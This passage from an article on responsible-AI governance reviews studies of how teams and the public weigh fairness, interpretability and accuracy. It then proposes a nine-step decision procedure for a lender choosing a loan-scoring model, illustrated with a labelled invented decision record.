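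One method turns values and other goals into rules about what a system must do in a given situation, and software checks the rules for conflicts. In a test on a system of body sensors that monitors patients' health, the software found that a patient could switch to partial monitoring while the system was still tracking them outdoors. One rule then required the tracking to continue while another required it to stop. People have to resolve such conflicts, and the method records their decisions and reasons.

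The lender could use a similar check before it builds anything. The check would reveal, for example, the conflict between honest refusal letters, separate cut-offs and the ban on treating people differently by group.

The lender has to sort specific requirements, rather than broad values, into fixed and negotiable ones, because most broad values contain both. On fairness, the law forbids the lender to refuse someone because of their race, but the lender may have some choice about the size of an opportunity gap. Similarly, it must give true reasons for a refusal but can choose how many lines its table has.

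Software can find conflicts only between rules that someone has written, so people still have to notice the tensions. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a three-hour training session in which small groups work on a realistic case, such as a self-driving taxi that blocks an ambulance at a hospital entrance. Participants identify the ethical issues, link them to standard requirements, choose measures to address them and discuss any tensions between requirements. They are usually limited to eight measures, which forces them to set priorities.

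Prégent and Grinbaum ran 11 pilot sessions in 2026 with 432 participants, mostly engineering students. Only 15 attended the session for AI researchers and engineers. Technical participants sometimes focused on one obvious problem and overlooked others, while those acting as reviewers often tried to fix everything. Participants also struggled to describe tensions until they had considered specific measures, so the training now covers tensions last.

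This finding complicates the advice to identify tensions at the start. The lender can respond by sketching several designs early and looking for conflicts between them, instead of asking its staff whether fairness and interpretability conflict in general.

### How teams decide in practice

For *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), Sanderson, Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. When principles conflicted, teams had often favoured one instead of asking the people concerned to weigh the options together. They also tended to assess risks only once, even when a system might keep learning. One interviewee thought explainability was needed only until people knew that a system worked. Another had sometimes chosen a model that performed slightly worse because its reasoning was easier to explain.

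*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) found that only a few practitioners treated fairness as non-negotiable and extended deadlines to test for it. Others delayed a launch only for problems too serious to ignore, or delivered on time and formally told their supervisors or customers which problems remained. A third group addressed fairness only if the client explicitly required it. A lender's procedure is therefore unlikely to have much effect unless someone has the authority to delay a launch.

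There is very little evidence that formal frameworks improve the systems teams build. Sanderson and colleagues proposed their three-part framework without testing it, and Silva Junior and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a single case. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what participants learned. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of governance tools, notes a lack of empirically proven methods and reports that many auditing tools show no clear sign of consultation with practitioners or the people affected.

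In one study with a control group, described by Maalej and colleagues, people who worked with a vocabulary of sustainability terms produced more concrete sustainability requirements than people who did not. This suggests that prompts can change what a team writes down, but not that the finished system will be better. The case for a procedure therefore depends on the reasons for each step, and a lender should drop steps that take time without changing decisions.

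### Whose priorities count?

The people who build AI systems may have different priorities from the people those systems affect. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a sample of 516 people matched to the US census, 607 online crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners. These counts exclude inattentive participants.

Participants chose the five values they thought most important from a list of 12. In the public sample, 76 per cent chose safety, and more than 60 per cent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public was almost evenly split, while practitioners were more likely to favour fairness. Participants across the three samples tended to put fairness first for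 a bank's loan model, but they put performance first for a medical system.

About 52 per cent of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the public sample, and this political difference accounted for roughly 27 per cent of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, so a lender can't assume it knows what a disadvantaged group will want. The practitioners may not be typical of their profession, because most responded to an open call on Twitter.

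The survey doesn't cover the lender's main conflict, because respondents never had to choose between fairness and transparency. Its description of fairness was also ambiguous, because it included both treating all people equally and working equally well for everyone. A lender that uses one cut-off for everybody treats them equally, but it might need a different cut-off for each group to make the system work equally well for everyone.

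*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Representative samples in the United States and Britain rated the importance of understandable AI at about 3.7 out of 5, averaged across a range of uses. In other studies, participants chose a point on a scale from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce.

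The preference was weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and stakes and scarcity made very little difference. One end of the scale also described a useless system. The result doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for a readable model, and it gives a lender no reason to reject a table as accurate as its black box.

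People may answer differently when they have time to study the question. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the evidence. They voted on three systems in four settings:

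| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical settings, jurors cared most about the result. Some compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where winners need to know they won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors put more weight on explanations, which could help people improve their prospects and help humans find and correct bias. Some jurors valued explanation partly as a means to fairness.

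Recruitment is probably the closest setting to lending, because rejected applicants can try again in both. But it was also where the juries disagreed. Jurors in Manchester split equally across the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one, so a lender that convened only one jury could easily mistake its verdict for the public's view.

How much the setting matters may depend on which settings researchers compare. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) compared preferences for decisions on insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. Preferences differed significantly between these settings for only two trade-offs, both between fairness and the risk of revealing information about the training data. All four settings involve consequential decisions about individuals, so they may be more alike than medical diagnosis and film recommendations, which Jakesch and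 colleagues compared.

Asking a language model what applicants want would be cheaper, but its answers may sound more like those of AI practitioners. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned*, gave Jakesch and colleagues' questions to language models. The eight models they studied most closely put fairness among the top five values in 99 per cent of runs. Each model's ranking of values correlated more strongly with the practitioners' ranking (0.69 to 0.88) than with the public's (0.37 to 0.53).

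The models were also inconsistent. They rated transparency as very important in banking, but often gave it low priority when they ranked specific requirements for a banking system. The study used older models such as o1 and Gemini 2.0, and newer ones may behave differently. A lender would still have to compare a model's answers with those of real applicants before relying on the model.

Even perfect information about people's preferences wouldn't settle the choice because, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, preferences don't establish what anyone ought to do. If nine in ten of a lender's customers belong to Group A, most customers might approve a rule that treats Group D unfairly. A vote also can't remove a refused applicant's legal right to a true reason for the refusal.

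A team can still learn from people's preferences that its assumptions are unusual or that it has overlooked a harm. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify choices that go against commonly held preferences. This seems a sensible use of the evidence, because the team remains responsible for the decision but can't ignore the people affected by it.

### A procedure for the lender

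The lender can combine the most defensible parts of these approaches into nine steps:

1. Write down what the model is for and whom it affects, including good borrowers whom it might refuse. CSIRO advises teams to decide how they will handle people who belong to several groups at once, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group to test.
2. Set the fixed limits before testing any designs. These include the law and any commitments that the lender refuses to trade away. CSIRO, for example, advises against correcting unfairness by randomising predictions in clinical tasks where this would be ethically unjustifiable, and a lender could rule out lotteries for loans.
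3. Agree with applicants and loan officers on how to measure the negotiable objectives. Testing whether applicants can work out their own result is better than counting the lines in a table. The lender should also measure how well its current process does, so that it has something to compare the designs with.
4. Sketch several designs and look for conflicts between them.
5. Search for designs that avoid the conflict, including other models of almost equal accuracy, and set a time limit for the search.
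6. Choose among the designs that meet the fixed limits, using the six conditions to test the argument for the choice. If the lender also uses a weighted score, it should check whether reasonable changes to the weights alter the result. The person who decides must be able to delay the launch.
7. Record the choice, the rejected designs, the people who lose by it and any disagreement.
8. Let refused applicants appeal to someone who can change the decision, and count successful appeals by group.
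9. Review the model on a fixed date, and earlier if the results cross a limit set in advance.

A small lender can do most of this in a few meetings, although the testing takes longer. It should do more where a refusal would cause more harm, so a mortgage model needs a wider search and more consultation than one for small overdrafts.

### A completed decision record

In this invented case, the lender tests four designs on past applicants, including 1,000 good borrowers from each group. Each design's decisions are correct for 84 per cent of the applicants.

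| Test result | Six-line table | Nine-line table | Additive model | Constrained black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved in Group A | 80% | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| Good borrowers approved in Group D | 70% | 72% | 73% | 76% |
| Opportunity gap | 10 points | 7 points | 6 points | 1 point |
| Applicants who could work out their own result, out of 100 | 90 | 84 | 35 | 3 |
| Letters with a misleading main reason, out of 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

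The lender then completes its record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide who gets a personal loan of up to £10,000 by predicting who will repay |
| People affected | Applicants, especially good borrowers whom the model refuses, and the loan officers who hear appeals |
| Fixed limits, set before testing | One rule for everyone, with no use of protected attributes. No misleading reasons. An opportunity gap of no more than 8 points, which is the gap in the loan officers' past decisions. |
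| Conflict | The six-line table is the easiest to use but has the largest gap |
| Search | Three weeks, covering tables with up to 12 lines |
| Designs ruled out | Six-line table, because its gap exceeds the limit. Black box, because some of its letters are misleading. |
| Choice | Nine-line table |
| Reason | The additive model's gap is only one point smaller, and far fewer applicants could work out their own result |
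| Who loses | The table refuses 28% of good borrowers in Group D and 21% in Group A. In Group A, this is one point more than under the six-line table. |
| People consulted | 24 past applicants, half of whom had been refused, and six loan officers. Seven applicants preferred the additive model because of its smaller gap. |
| Weaknesses | Repayment by refused applicants is an estimate. The true gap could be nearly 4 points larger or smaller. |
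| Safeguards | Published table, online calculator and monthly checks of a sample of letters |
| Appeals | A loan officer who did not handle the application checks the data, considers new evidence and can approve the loan |
| Review | After six months and then every year. Sooner if the gap exceeds 8 points or appeals overturn more than 5% of refusals. |
| Responsible | The head of lending makes the decision, and the head of compliance can delay the launch |

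The margin of error is too large for the test to establish that the nine-line table meets the 8-point limit or that the six-line table fails it. Testing four times as many good borrowers would halve the margin to about 2 points. If the lender doesn't have enough records for that, it should treat the choice as provisional, which is why the first review comes after only six months.

The record gives a refused borrower in Group D something specific to dispute. They could argue that the lender should not have used its loan officers' past decisions as the standard, since those decisions may also have been unfair. They could also ask why the lender stopped searching after three weeks, or why it didn't try to correct the black box's letters. Without the record, the borrower wouldn't know to raise these points, though the lender might have good answers to them.

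The record is also useful within the lender. A new manager who wants to bring back the six-line table because it is simpler can see from the record that the lender rejected it for its 10-point gap. If new data show that the two tables have the same gap, the reason for using the longer one no longer holds, and the manager can propose the change.
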